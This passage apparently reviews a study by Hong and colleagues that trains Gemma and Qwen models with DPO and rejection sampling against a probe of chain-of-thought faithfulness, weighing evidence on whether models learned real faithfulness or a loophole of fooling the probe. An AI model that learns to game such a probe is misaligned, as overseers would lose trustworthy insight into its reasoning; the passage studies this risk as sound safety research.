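The rise in multiplication is the paper's best evidence against the loophole, since fooling a probe would not make the answer depend on the written numbers. But Hong and colleagues chose the cases in a way that inflates the rise. The labels for multiplication come from the same kind of corruption test, either directly or through a probe trained on its results. Suppose training did nothing and a model followed its partial products in a random half of attempts. If one picked the problems that failed the test before training and passed it afterwards, reusing those test results would show a rise from 0%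 to 100%, while fresh corruptions would show no rise. The figure for the whole test set is fairer, and it shows the same pattern with smaller changes.

Gemma's accuracy on multiplication rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, which offers some independent support because rejection sampling did not select for correct answers. A model that starts adding up its partial products properly should improve like this, although practice on many worked multiplications might also help.

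The flat rates on the other tasks are harder to interpret. For Qwen, the internal label was "no" both before and after in most of the cases that moved. Changing the text was enough in these cases, without fooling the probe, so they barely test the loophole. Removing a hint also changed about 60% of outputs, which is odd if many of the hints had no influence. Some of these changes may be random variation, which rerunning the same prompt without an intervention would measure. The rest would mean that the probe misses some of the influence it is supposed to detect.

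For hints, a better check is to replace the probe with a measure of behaviour. Hong and colleagues recalculated the alignment score using whether the answer had switched to the hinted option, which can be observed without decoding the hidden states. With DPO, the gains by this measure were 67% to 73% as large as the gains by the probe, so most of the improvement also appears in behaviour. The remainder could be overfitting to the probe or noise in two imperfect measures.

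The training was also brief and used low learning rates, with one pass over the data for DPO and one or two for rejection sampling. Longer or more aggressive training would make the model more likely to learn to exploit weaknesses in the probe. To detect this, a developer would need to train a new probe on the altered model, because the old one can lose accuracy when the hidden states change. The developer would also need to keep at least one causal test out of the reward.
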